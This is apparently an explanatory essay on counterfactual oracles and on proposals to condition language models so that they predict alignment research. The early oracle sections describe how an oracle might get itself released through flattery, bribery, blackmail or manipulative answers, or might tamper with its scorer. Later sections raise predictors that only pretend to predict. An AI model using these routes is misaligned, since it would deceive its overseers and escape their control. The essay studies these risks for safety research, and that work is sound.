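# Using language models to predict counterfactual worlds: what carried over from counterfactual oracles

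## Oracles that answer as if nobody will read the answer

A counterfactual oracle is a proposed design for an artificial intelligence (AI) that answers questions about the future as though nobody will ever read its answers. Stuart Armstrong, at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, developed it in the 2010s to get useful forecasts from a system too capable to trust. In 2022 and 2023, several researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their makers intend, applied the idea to language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. They proposed giving a model a description of a world in which careful people had done valuable work, for instance on AI safety, and reading the text it predicts that world would contain. Many of the difficulties with this plan, and some of the remedies, first came up in the earlier work on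 oracles.

### How an answer can steer the world

In this literature, an oracle is an AI system that acts on the world only by answering questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined oracles as one way to control a superintelligent system and found that even this narrow approach is hard to make safe. The difficulty is that people consult an oracle in order to act on what it tells them, so every answer changes the world a little, and a system that understands its readers well enough can choose its answers for their effects.

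Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, list some ways an oracle could get itself released, including flattery and feigned goodwill, bribery, blackmail, and innocent-looking answers whose distant effects lead someone to release it. They mention informal role-playing games in which the person playing the oracle surprisingly often persuaded the person playing the guard to let it out. Since nobody knows how persuasive a future system might be, they assume the worst case, in which at least one of the oracle's possible outputs leads to its escape and escape brings the highest possible reward. An oracle that maximises reward then gives that output whatever the question was.

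Influence doesn't require escape, though. It can come in through the scoring. A proper scoring rule is a way of scoring forecasts under which a forecaster does best, on average, by reporting its true expectation. The familiar example is the negative squared error, −(F − o)², where F is the quantity in question and o is the forecast. The average of this score equals minus the variance of F, minus the squared distance between o and the mean of F. The forecaster can do nothing about the variance, so it should put o at the mean. Armstrong and O'Rourke also give a general recipe: for any strictly convex, differentiable function g, the score g(o) + (F − o)·g′(o) is proper. (On average this score is the height, above the mean of F, of the line that touches the curve g at o. Such a line lies below a convex curve everywhere except where it touches, so the best place to touch is at the mean.)

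All of this assumes that the forecast does not affect F. If people read o and react, the forecaster can influence the variance, and the same rule then rewards forecasts that make the world easier to predict. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* gives the example of a highly trusted oracle that forecasts the stock market. If it forecasts a crash, investors sell and cause one.

A prediction that comes true when it is published and acted on is a fixed point, or a self-fulfilling prophecy. The idea long predates AI safety. Heitzig (2026) recounts in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* that social scientists argued for decades over whether a public forecast of human behaviour could ever be right, until Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, proved in 1954 that under suitable conditions at least one correct public forecast exists. But there may be several. Heitzig imagines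 a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and whose investors also read the answer. Announcing a 10% chance would deter investors and make 10% correct, while announcing 90% would attract them and make 90% correct. Accuracy alone can't determine which number to report, and the choice affects the company's chance of success.

### The erasure event

Armstrong and O'Rourke's design sometimes switches the oracle off and discards its answer, and rewards the oracle only on those occasions. Discarding every answer would be safe, but it would make the oracle useless. One episode runs as follows.

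1. People ask about some measurable quantity F, such as a company's share price in three months, and the oracle produces a forecast o.
2. With a small probability, an erasure event E happens: the setup hides the forecast from everyone.
3. If E does not happen, the operators shut the oracle down immediately with a reward of zero. Only afterwards do they read o.
4. If E does happen, nobody ever reads o. An automatic system stores it, waits for events to unfold, looks up F in a source chosen beforehand, and gives the oracle the score S(F, o), where S is a proper scoring rule.

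Let I_E equal 1 when erasure happens and 0 when it doesn't. The reward is then

R = I_E · S(F, o).

Write 𝔼 for an expected value and P(E) for the probability of erasure. The oracle's expected reward is P(E) · 𝔼[S(F, o) | E], since every other case contributes zero. The oracle has no way to alter P(E), so all it can do is choose the o that scores best when erasure happens. Because S is proper, that choice is

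o = 𝔼(F | E),

the expected value of F given that nobody reads the forecast.

This target doesn't change when the oracle changes its answer. If E happens, no person sees o, so no person can react to it, and 𝔼(F | E, o) is the same for every o. A proper scoring rule works only if the report doesn't affect the outcome, and the design makes that true in exactly the episodes that carry a reward. This also removes the incentive to write an escape message, because in any episode where a person could fall for it, the oracle has already received a reward of zero.

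*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) presents the same argument as a graph, with one copy of the world in which people read the answer and another in which they don't. The reward depends only on the second copy. No path leads from the actual state of the world to the reward, so the oracle gains nothing by changing that state. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe the wider family of methods that this one belongs to in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017). One aim of those methods is to make an agent behave as if some event, in this case somebody reading the answer, could never happen, even when the agent knows that it can.

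The guarantee depends on a few conditions. The automatic scorer must resist tampering, because only the scorer processes the forecast while a reward is still at stake. The oracle must optimize only for reward in the current episode, since otherwise it might use its current answer to get an easier question later. The operators must not ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first would then be predicting a world that the second has influenced.

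### Twenty-six companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke built a small simulation to show the difference between the erased world and the published one. It has 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees the forecast, company number i earns a profit of 26 − i, so profits run from 25 down to 0. If the forecast is published, the company earns 70% of that profit plus 60% of the forecast. The oracle is a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. It takes a company's identity as input, predicts its profit, and learns only from erased episodes.

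The oracle's error falls to zero on erased episodes but not on published ones. Further training can't fix this, because the network has learned to predict what happens when nobody reads the forecast. For example, if a company's undisturbed profit is 6, the trained oracle predicts 6. Investors and customers read this, and the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The only forecast that would come true on publication is 10.5, the solution to p = 4.2 + 0.6p.

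Now suppose someone trained an ordinary forecaster on the outcomes that followed its published forecasts. It would predict 6, and profit would be 7.8. It would then predict 7.8, and profit would be 8.88. A forecast of 8.88 would lead to about 9.5, and so on until forecast and profit matched at 10.5. The forecasts would have raised the company's profit by 75%, even if the forecaster wasn't scheming. The counterfactual oracle keeps predicting 6 because the 7.8 never enters its training data.

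The experiment is modest evidence, because a network this small has no representation of investors and couldn't manipulate them if it did. The simulation confirms the arithmetic of the design and shows how much the design reduces accuracy, but it can't show how a system capable of persuasion would behave under the same reward.

### The same design in machine-learning terms

Armstrong and O'Rourke wrote about an agent that maximises reward. Two years later, Wei Dai (2019) restated the design in machine learning terms in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, whose title contains nearly all of the restatement.

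The first ingredient is supervised learning, in which a model produces an output, a program measures its distance from a correct answer (the label), and training adjusts the model to reduce that distance. Dai adds the requirement, which people usually take for granted, that the model's output must not influence the label. The output therefore stays hidden until the program compares the two. The second ingredient is online learning, meaning that training continues while the system is in use, so that the model can keep up as the world changes. The third is the random choice of training episodes. On this reading, "erasure" means an episode randomly chosen for training. In the other episodes, people read the output and the model learns nothing.

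Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, had reached much the same construction while working on how to supervise machines that make decisions far faster than people can review them, such as those that trade assets or run heavy equipment. Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* describes his solution. Before each decision, the system flips a biased coin that comes up heads perhaps 0.001% of the time, and it consults a human only on heads. Either way, it predicts what the human would say if the coin came up heads, and it acts on that prediction. A system making a million decisions a day would consult its overseer about ten times, and the overseer could spend hours on each case.

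Christiano calls this counterfactual oversight. Formally, it is the same conditional prediction as before, with E replaced by "the coin came up heads" and F by the overseer's verdict. The coin has to be real, at least for now, because occasionally consulting the overseer gives the predictor an actual experiment to predict and data to learn from.

A commenter on *Contest*, a 2019 post in which Armstrong offered $1,000 for good questions to put to an oracle, asked whether this design was an attempt to rebuild supervised learning on top of reinforcement learning, and whether anyone would do that in practice instead of using supervised learning directly. Engineers already train models on labelled examples and then use them, so what does erasure add?

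Christiano had answered most of this in advance. Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* grants that the scheme is close to ordinary practice and would be overkill in most cases. But the usual routine of collecting data, training once and deploying has two known weaknesses: the world drifts away from the training data, and the model may have learned coincidental patterns in that data that don't hold elsewhere. Under counterfactual oversight, any case may be chosen for training, and the choice is made only after the model has given its output. If the model cannot predict the choice, training cases and real cases cannot differ in any way it can detect, so good behaviour on training cases carries over to real ones, which ordinary practice does not guarantee.

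A second answer seems to me more important for forecasts that people act on. Ordinary retraining produces the drift from 6 to 10.5 when the labels come from a world where people have already read the forecasts.

The rule of training only on episodes in which nobody sees the output prevents that drift. This rule is a real addition, although the critics are right that the rest of the method is familiar.

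Dai was less satisfied with the safety claim, and said the 2017 paper was wrong or misleading to describe its designs as both safe and useful. A model that can only approximate human behaviour might imitate something human-like with values no human has. Training might also produce a model that pursues a goal other than the one the scoring rewards, which alignment researchers call inner misalignment.

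Alex Turner objected in the comments that the scorer is a physical machine in the same world as the oracle, so calling it secure assumes away the danger that the oracle will tamper with it. Christiano replied that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the model, doesn't push towards tampering, so the worry belongs under inner alignment. Dai at first accepted this, but then saw that even a model whose goal is to match the label could do so by changing the label. The design needs a model that minimises its error while ignoring any influence it has over the label. Dai thought this "a rather unnatural kind of agent" for training to find, and nobody in the exchange showed how to get one.

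Christiano had also asked Armstrong whether the design needed a reward-maximising agent. Stuart Armstrong (2019) explains in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* that a system that only predicts the next item in a series of observations is enough, provided that a special signal enters the series whenever an erasure happens. To get a counterfactual forecast, the operators ask for the most likely next observation given that the signal has just appeared, which puts the erasure condition in the input instead of the reward.

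### What the design costs

The first limitation is on the questions people can ask. In an erasure, a machine has to score the answer without human help, so F must be something that a machine can look up. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment works. The question yields useful information only if, when erasure happens, somebody actually tests the treatment and the result reaches the scorer. People also can't have a long conversation with the oracle to clarify what the question meant.

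Some of these limits can be relaxed. In *Contest*, Armstrong considers a funder with a million possible AI safety projects and no idea which is best. The funder commits to picking two teams at random if an erasure occurs, funding both for a year and then comparing their work. The oracle can then forecast which team would most consistently beat a random rival. This brings back human judgement, but only from people who never saw the forecast. The funder must honour the commitment whenever an erasure occurs, and the oracle learns more slowly when erasures are rarer. At one erasure per thousand questions, a thousand training examples take about a million questions.

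The second drawback is that the answers describe a world slightly unlike ours. How much this matters depends on the use. In the simulation, every published profit comes out 30% above the forecast, so an investor who only wants to know which company will earn most still picks the right one. But when readers rush to prevent what a forecast describes, it can be wrong about whether the event happens at all. For example, a forecast epidemic may never come because the warning led to a successful vaccination campaign.

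Heitzig takes this as a reason to drop the counterfactual question altogether. Anyone who reads the answer knows that the premise "I never learn this answer" is false, so when the outcome depends on what the reader believes, the answer describes the wrong world. People consult oracles to be influenced by them, and Heitzig would rather keep that influence and stop the oracle from choosing among fixed points. The objection is sound for forecasts meant to guide the events they describe. It is weaker when the reader wants a baseline, such as how bad the epidemic would be if nobody acted.

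The counterfactual question is still in use. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes a purely predictive "Scientist AI", suggests asking for the probability of an event on the assumption that the system's output is deleted at once. It warns that if the imagined scenario contradicts what the model learned in training, the conditional probability is undefined, and any number would pass as an answer. Armstrong's version largely avoids this problem because its erasures do sometimes happen, so the condition always refers to something real.

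One entry in Armstrong's contest avoided the second problem by asking for text instead of a forecast. It proposed that the oracle predict the best posts that would appear on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment research, over some future period in which nobody had seen the oracle's answer. A program would score the prediction by its similarity to the posts that people later rated highest. A sound argument in a predicted post would still be sound if nobody ended up writing the post, whereas a profit forecast loses its value if profits turn out differently. Another reader asked what would happen if an AI in that future had written some of the posts to manipulate their readers.

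## How the proposals turn a language model into such a predictor

The contest entry that asked for future forum posts needed a machine that could write them, and language models can. As in Armstrong's design, a prediction made during their ordinary training can't change the outcome it is scored against, which here is text that people have already written. The proposals of 2022 and 2023 build on this. They give the model the beginning of a document and let it continue, whereas the oracle papers ask for a quantity.

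### From the next token to a likely world

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. During pretraining, the model makes these predictions throughout an enormous collection of text, mostly from the internet. If it gave probability q to the token that actually came next, the penalty is −log q, known as the cross-entropy loss. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average penalty.

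This penalty, with its sign reversed, is a proper scoring rule. Suppose "rain" follows a certain phrase 70% of the time and "snow" follows it otherwise. A model that gives "rain" a probability of 0.7 has an average penalty of 0.61 (in natural logarithms). At 0.9 the penalty is 0.76, and at 0.5 it is 0.69. So the model does best by matching the real frequencies, as far as its memory and computing power allow.

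In *Training goals for large language models*, Johannes Treutlein (2022) treats a language model as a probability distribution over whole texts, since multiplying the next-token probabilities together gives the probability of a document. Prompting the model then means conditioning this distribution on the prompt. The probability of a continuation given a prompt is the probability of the prompt followed by the continuation, divided by the probability of the prompt.

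So far this is only arithmetic. The proposals add a claim about what a very good model would have to do to get the probabilities right. On the account that James Lucassen and Evan Hubinger (2022) give in *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, prompting a model amounts to asking how a text would go on if it had turned up in the training data. Texts turn up for reasons, and a good guess at the reasons makes for a better guess at the next line. Write x for the prompt, y for the continuation and w for a possible state of the world. An ideal predictor would then compute

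P(y | x) = Σ_w P(w | x) · P(y | w, x), with P(w | x) proportional to P(w) · P(x | w).

The predictor estimates what comes next in each world where somebody might have written the prompt. It weights each estimate by how plausible that world was to begin with and how likely that world was to produce the prompt.

Arun Jose's *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* (2022) gives the example of a prompt that describes an asteroid about to hit the Earth and introduces an excerpt from the last public broadcast before the impact. To write the broadcast, a strong enough model would work out how society had changed by then and whether communications would fail some time before the impact. Jose stresses that the model picks worlds by likelihood. If someone asks for a world with a lot of paperclips, the likely result is a person buying paperclips in a shop, because that departs much less from the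 world we know than a machine that turns everything into paperclips.

The model also infers earlier events from later ones. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn et al., 2023) gives the example that if people find buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was very probably there yesterday. In another example, a model with little information about Hubinger may infer from his leaving the San Francisco Bay Area that he went home to his family, but a model with the information that he grew up there may infer an earthquake. The user supplies the observation, and the model infers an explanation that can change when it has more information.

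The claim is that large models come to behave roughly as if they added up possible worlds, though no one supposes that they literally do. Hubinger and colleagues argue against the idea that a model only imitates one writer at a time, because what people write depends on their surroundings, and a model of the writer alone wouldn't predict it. They expect a model to represent a writer's immediate surroundings in some detail and distant events only roughly, since knowing about distant events improves the next prediction less. This argument gives a reason why knowledge of the world would lower the loss, but it can't establish how any particular trained model makes its predictions.

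### The camera and the diamond

Hubinger and colleagues base their description of such a predictor on *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Mark Xu and Ajeya Cotra. In the report's example, a camera watches a diamond in a vault, and an AI system predicts what the camera will show. A thief could steal the diamond and put a screen in front of the camera that makes the footage look as if the diamond had never moved. Someone with a perfect prediction of the footage would therefore still not know whether the diamond was safe.

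The predictor may well represent the theft internally, since predicting the picture requires information about the screen. Christiano and co-authors call this information the predictor's latent knowledge and look for a way to extract it. Without a way to do so, planning with such a predictor is dangerous. If people always choose the action predicted to make the cameras show the most happy faces, they may choose one that produces happy faces only on camera.

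*Conditioning Predictive Models* discusses what people could safely do with a predictor while that problem remains unsolved. It uses "camera" for any process that turns the world into data. A language model's camera is a chain of steps: something happens, somebody writes about it, the writing reaches the internet, a program collects it, filters discard some of it, and the rest becomes tokens. This camera can't capture anything that doesn't pass through the whole chain, just as the camera in the vault can't capture the wall behind it.

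A user can therefore set conditions only on what the camera would record, not on what is true. The paper calls these observation conditionals. For example, a user can tell the model to assume that the camera shows a diamond, but not that the diamond is in the vault. A user also can't make the model assume that researchers have solved the alignment problem. The prompt can contain an article reporting that they have, but such an article might exist because they succeeded, because they made a mistake nobody noticed, or because somebody wrote fiction or lied. Even the source of a text is hard to establish, since anybody can type "New York Times" above an article that never appeared on the newspaper's website.

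Armstrong's version for sequence predictors, in which a special signal marks each erasure, also conditions on an observation. The operators built the device that sends the signal, so they have good reason to think that the signal accompanies a hidden answer. With a sentence in a prompt, no such device links the sentence to what it describes.

### Who proposed what

The line of thought began with the pseudonymous writer janus, whose 2021 essay *Language models are multiverse generators* described prompting as choosing a branch of possible history and letting the model continue it. Hubinger and colleagues adopt the phrase but add that the branches exist only in the model's expectations. Jose credits janus with the strategy of using such models for alignment research. Treutlein credits the main idea to Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds.

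Adam Jermyn's first post on conditioning these models (2022), which Jose and Treutlein both discuss, assumes a nearly perfect predictor. It describes, among other things, a world that has banned machine learning, leaving researchers thousands of years to solve alignment. His follow-up, *Conditioning generative models with restrictions* (2022), drops the assumption of near-perfection. It allows conditioning only on observations that come after the training data ends, and it excludes any setup in which the model searches for a fixed point of its own predictions. The basic request is now only for five years of future posts on the Alignment Forum. A user could also steer the imagined researchers towards a neglected part of the problem, or ask what they wish they had worked on instead.

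On 1 September 2022 Lucassen and Hubinger described how someone might set up such a prediction. To have the model predict a world that cooperates on alignment, the user writes fake press statements, news stories and research papers in which everyone has suddenly agreed that the problem matters. The user puts these in the prompt, followed by the title of a survey of alignment research from 2020 to 2030, and the model writes the survey. Most of their post is about when the risks of doing this are worth taking.

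The best-known text in this group, Conjecture's *Simulators* (2022) by janus, appeared the next day. It argues that a GPT-type model is a simulator, distinct from the characters and processes it produces, which the essay calls simulacra. A simulated character can pursue goals while the simulator has none. Jose and Treutlein had picked up these ideas before the essay came out, so the order of publication doesn't reliably show who influenced whom.

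In January 2023, Rubi Hudson, Jermyn and Treutlein published *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, which counts generative models as a type of oracle and announces further work on them. That work was *Conditioning Predictive Models*, the fullest statement of the approach, by Hubinger, Jermyn, Treutlein, Hudson and Kate Woolverton. The paper is dated 19 January 2023 and came out in February, with a series of forum posts that covers it section by section.

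These writers agree on much, but they did not reach their views independently. Hubinger mentored Treutlein, Jose, Lucassen and Hudson while they wrote their posts, and Jermyn's follow-up came partly from discussions with Hubinger.

### Asking for a solution to alignment

The paper's standard example is predicting the results of people doing AI safety research. Hubinger and colleagues tried this on a version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI had fine-tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model towards outputs that people rate highly. They set the temperature to zero, so the model chose the most probable token at every step.

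Hubinger and colleagues first prompted the model with only a title, "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". The continuation began with a statement that, unfortunately, no single solution exists, followed by recommendations to define the system's goals and develop an ethical framework for it. They think this is a fair prediction, because a paper with that title published today would probably discuss what a solution might involve without containing one.

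They then put "ARC Technical Report:" in front of the same title. ARC is the Alignment Research Center, which published *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. This time the continuation was the introduction to a report. It included the claim that the report "presents a full solution" and an outline listing a review of the problem, a set of principles and strategies, and a discussion of further research.

The comparison does illustrate the mechanism, because the model produced a different kind of document when the apparent source changed and the request stayed the same. Lucassen and Hubinger's fake news stories rely on the same effect on a larger scale.

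These continuations are much weaker evidence that conditioning improves the research itself. The second claims to have a solution, but the printed passage contains no technical idea that the first lacks. This is another case of the diamond problem, because a report that only claims to solve alignment can have the same introduction as one that does. Hubinger and colleagues say they can't tell whether they got the model's best attempt. They also used a fine-tuned model, so some of its behaviour may come from RLHF rather than from predicting real documents. The original model without fine-tuning tended to repeat itself or reproduce memorised text at temperature zero, although it too seemed not to predict a real solution under the bare title.

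Each sample was the team's first attempt, not one selected from a larger set. But one sample per prompt can't separate the effect of ARC's name from that of any official-looking label. An earlier draft had an example with a future date in place of ARC's name. The team removed it after further tests left them unsure that the date had any effect. A better experiment would try many titles and have researchers grade the resulting proposals without knowing which title produced each one.

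A commenter on Treutlein's post raised a more basic doubt about what a prompt can extract. Minerva, a language model that had recently surprised people with its mathematics, learned from a great many examples of the reasoning its makers wanted, but the commenter pointed out that nobody has billions of tokens of people solving problems closely related to alignment. Treutlein agreed that prompting a model trained on human text probably wouldn't yield a textbook from the future. He had more hope for a gradual scheme in which researchers fine-tune the model on alignment papers and posts, use it to draft and criticise new ones, train it further on the results, and repeat.

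### The two designs compared

| | Counterfactual oracle | Conditioned predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | A random device really does hide some answers | A prompt describes a situation, often one that never happened |
| Training | Scores for answers that nobody read | Prediction of text that people had already written |
| Output | Usually a number, such as a company's profit | Text of any length |
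| Assumed system | An agent that maximises reward | A model that only predicts |
| Check on the answer | A machine looks up the outcome after an erasure | Usually no outcome to look up |

Some of this comparison comes from the proposals themselves. Treutlein calls the approach "a kind of oracle AI" and discusses Armstrong's design at length. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* suggests that a generative model, given tokens describing a counterfactual state of the world, might serve as a counterfactual oracle if it generalises in the right way. *Conditioning Predictive Models* cites Armstrong and O'Rourke for a narrower idea, a prompt in which people have promised to ignore the predictor's output for certain values of a random number. Treating every described world as a stand-in for the erasure event is an interpretation that goes further than that citation.

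janus would resist part of it. Earlier writers on AI safety sorted possible systems into agents, which pursue a goal unaided, genies, which carry out an order and wait for the next, and oracles. As Scott Alexander explains in *Janus' Simulators*, janus thinks GPT is none of these. An oracle that someone asks how to stop global warming replies with a plan of its own. A pretrained language model given the same words produces whatever would probably follow them, which might be a plan, a joke or a list of further questions. A language model can still be an oracle in the sense that it acts on the world only through its output. But its output isn't necessarily its answer.

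The two designs look most alike in their training, but that is also where the likeness is most misleading. Treutlein reaches Armstrong's idea through decision markets, in which traders forecast the results of several possible actions and someone then takes the one that looks best. Only forecasts about the chosen action are scored, so a trader who can forecast one action very well gains by making the others look bad. One known remedy is to take every action with some probability and weight the scores so that a trader's expected reward doesn't depend on which action looks best. Erasure likewise keeps an oracle's expected reward from depending on how people respond to its answer.

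Treutlein then argues that training a language model to predict existing text is compatible with this kind of reasoning, but that RLHF is not, because it rewards text for its effect on the people who rate it. Jose makes the stronger claim that training on existing text would constantly discourage a model from taking account of its own influence, because doing so would make its predictions worse. Hubinger and colleagues instead conclude that training gives the model no reason either to consider its influence or to ignore it. The training data contains no cases in which the model's prediction affected the outcome, and none in which it could have done so but didn't.

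Armstrong and O'Rourke's companies show why the second view is right. One company's profit is 6 without a published forecast and 10.5 at the fixed point. One forecaster might always predict 6 for it, while another predicts 6 on old accounts but 10.5 when a live investor asks. If both learn only from old accounts, both have perfect records, so training doesn't favor either one. Under Armstrong's design, the second forecaster's prediction of 10.5 sometimes never reaches the investor. The company then earns 6, and the forecaster is penalized for the error. Jose's argument rules out only a model that treats past outcomes as depending on its predictions. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* accordingly warns that training on historical data can give a different result from training with erasures.

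Treutlein's gradual scheme is even less like a counterfactual oracle. It allows training on text that people wrote with the model's help, but not directly on evaluations of the model's output. The new training text then comes from people who have already read the model's earlier output, and retraining on such data made the company forecasts drift.

The condition also changes. In Armstrong's proposal, erasures sometimes actually happen. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) had already described a counterfactual oracle whose erasures happen only in its planning world, the model of the world it uses to choose an answer. The designers write the erasure into that planning world directly. Someone who writes a prompt has less control, because the language model must still infer what sort of world would contain that text. Lucassen and Hubinger assume that their model treats any copy of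 itself in the predicted world as one whose output nobody will read, "like a counterfactual oracle", whereas Armstrong's training was meant to produce that behaviour.

The two designs also make opposite assumptions about the machine. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the oracle would escape if it had a reason to, and they remove that reason. The later proposals assume that the model is only a predictor that makes each output the best prediction it can and doesn't choose early outputs to make later ones easier to predict. If that is true, a user has much less to fear from the model's own aims, but a carefully chosen prompt does nothing to restrain an agent that is pretending to predict.

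Users receive only text from the predictor. Treutlein prefers predicting text to answering questions truthfully because text gives training a clearer target. A system rewarded for accurate answers might concentrate on details that are easy to get right but useless to the reader, whereas a model that continues human writing reflects some of the writer's sense of what matters. Lucassen and Hubinger note that users can't get a political victory or a researcher's unwritten skill from a predicted world, although they might get a manual on how the victory came about or a long interview with the researcher.

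Erasures test an oracle on a random sample of the questions people actually ask, whereas pretraining tests a model on every token, but only in documents that exist. The world described in the prompt is a new case, and Treutlein acknowledges that training alone doesn't guarantee how the model will handle it. Even Jermyn's simple request for the next five years of forum posts would be hard to score, because people might read the predicted posts before writing the real ones.

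## Choosing the time and the evidence to condition on

Jermyn requests the next five years of forum posts, so the model has to predict the future. A user could instead request posts from a version of today in which research is further along, or from a past in which events went differently. This choice determines what the model has to work out before writing and which mistakes it is likely to make.

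### Asking about the future

To predict a forum post from 2050, a model has to infer how the world gets from the end of its training data to 2050, and then write what researchers would be saying by then. If this works, people get decades of insight early. But the pretraining data contains no documents from after its cutoff. Hubinger and colleagues note that the model has to estimate a text's date like any other hidden fact, and that a page headed "2050" may come from 2050, or somebody may have written it now and put that date on it. A model that has only predicted text from the past has good reason to favor the second explanation. It also has some reason to consider the first, because the training data already spans many years and developers sometimes fine-tune a model on newer text.

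The 2023 paper reports tests of which explanation GPT-3.5 favoured. Even when told explicitly to write from a future date, the model tended to use "today" to mean the actual present. The researchers also gave one version of the model newspaper excerpts under different dates and asked whether each was authentic. It often rejected an article dated after 2022 that it had accepted under an earlier date. But it was erratic, and could reject an article dated 2050 yet accept the same article dated 2100. It also accepted a report on the midterm elections dated to years without midterms, and a report of snow in New York in July. The paper tentatively concludes that GPT-3.5 treated text about the future as fiction. The evidence is weak, because a model that accepts a report of snow in July may hardly be using the date.

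van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, found a cleaner way to measure where a model places the present. They gave models openings such as "In 1960 there" and checked whether the likeliest next words were past forms ("was", "were") or present and future ones ("is", "are", "will"). The first year in which the present and future forms win is the model's implicit "now". In 13 models without fine-tuning, it fell within about ten months of the end of the training data, on average. They then tried to move it with a prompt that stated a different current year. Asked directly for the year, the models gave the stated one 94.6% of the time, across 351 target years. The year implied by their verbs matched it only 1.7% of the time.

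So a date in a prompt can change a model's answers about the date while the model still uses verb tenses that fit the old date. The verb test uses only a few words, and a long document full of later events might shift a model further. But the test suggests that a dateline alone is a weak way to condition a model on the year 2050.

Hubinger and colleagues propose two changes to training that might do better. One is to train the model on documents in order of date, so that it always predicts what comes next having seen only the past. A question about next month then has the same form as the questions it was trained on. But if the documents arrive in a steady stream, each prediction reaches only slightly ahead, and skill at predicting the next day may not extend to predicting the next decade. If there are long gaps between batches, the model gets few examples of predicting across one.

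Researchers have built some of what this step needs. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists ChronoGPT, a series of yearly checkpoints from 1999 to 2024, each trained only on text available by its date, and TiMaGPT, twelve small models with cutoffs between 2011 and 2022. Both are meant to keep hindsight out of forecasts. *Time-R1* (2025) comes closer to practising the step itself, though its model predicts a date rather than a document. It uses reinforcement learning on news from 2024 to teach a model whose knowledge ends in 2023 to predict an event's date from a headline and a summary.

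The other proposal is to tag every training document with its date and web address. Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds suggested putting the tags at random points in the text, so that a user can also have the model fill in a tag to predict a passage's source and date. To get a prediction of a future forum post, the user writes a tag with the forum's address and a date in 2030. The developers must never let a deliberately false tag into the training data, and should make that policy obvious to the model. False tags in a prompt do no harm as long as the model has learned that it is predicting the training data rather than whatever people type into it. A tag is still an observation that somebody could have faked, but it is much stronger evidence of a text's source than the words "New York Times" above an article.

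Models are now good at forecasting, though a model that can forecast doesn't necessarily do so when it continues a document. ForecastBench, as Epoch AI describes it, asks for probabilities of events whose outcomes are not yet known, with some questions taken from prediction markets and others generated from databases. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model at the time, and 0.081 for superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. (The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better.) By July 2026 the gap had closed, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. A test of equal accuracy between Cassi AI's entry and the superforecasters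 gave a p-value of 0.41, so the data give little reason to think their accuracy differs.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, while the models keep improving. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) adds that forecasters are given the current market price on market questions, and that none of 527 reliably beat it, so a model could do well on those questions by copying the price. Neither objection changes the overall conclusion that models can make useful predictions about events after their training. But we can only score a question after it resolves, so this record covers only months or a few years, and it consists of probabilities that people explicitly requested. Predicting a post from 2050 requires decades of guesses that fit together, from a model that nobody has told to forecast.

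### Asking about an altered present

If the prompt is set in the present, the model predicts text from a world much like today's in which the prompt exists, so it doesn't have to extrapolate to an unfamiliar future. But its output is limited to what somebody might plausibly write now. A model capable of first-rate alignment research could still fail to produce any, because no author in the predicted world would write it.

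The less likely the evidence in a prompt, the stranger its explanation becomes. If a prompt shows a complete solution to alignment published this week, a hoax or a manipulative AI explains it better than ordinary progress does. Hubinger and colleagues see a partial safeguard, because the model may predict a world that also differs in other ways. If the field had begun thirty years earlier, a solution this week would be much less surprising, which limits how strange the explanation has to be.

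Developers could also delete evidence that makes the condition implausible from the training data, so that the model would never learn that the described event didn't happen. But the deletion would then become part of the "camera", the process that collects the model's data, and the model may learn to predict filtered text, including its gaps. Hubinger and colleagues don't say whether developers should set the condition in the present or the future.

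### Asking about the past

There are two ways to ask a language model about the past. Developers can train a model only on text from before some date and let it predict forward, at most up to today. Or a user can take a model trained on text up to the present and describe a past that went differently. In both cases, the predicted world contains fewer malign AI systems that could have written the text and fewer readers of the model's own answers.

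Training only on old text is the cleaner approach. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, nearly all of it from Harvard's library. Because ordinary fine-tuning would have let modern language back in, they built the fine-tuning answers from old source passages, using only the words in the passage and a short list of function words.

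To test whether TypewriterLM's cutoff held, researchers collected 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025 and measured how improbable a description of each was under the model. The improbability begins to rise around the cutoff and stays higher afterwards, while Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model, shows no such rise. The researchers also asked TypewriterLM to explain events and give the year. One fine-tuned version got both right for 6.2% of the events before the cutoff and 0.1% of those after it. The 0.1% is weak evidence against leakage, because a model that recalls so few of the events it did read about would also miss most of what had leaked in. Talkie-1930, a larger model with a 1930 cutoff, scored 34.5% on earlier events, and it can name the American president of 1936, which suggests that some later information leaked into its training data.

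Some leaks came through library records. If a journal began before 1913, the catalogue may list that starting year even for volumes printed decades later. This is how text about the Civil Rights Act of 1964 got into TypewriterLM's training data.

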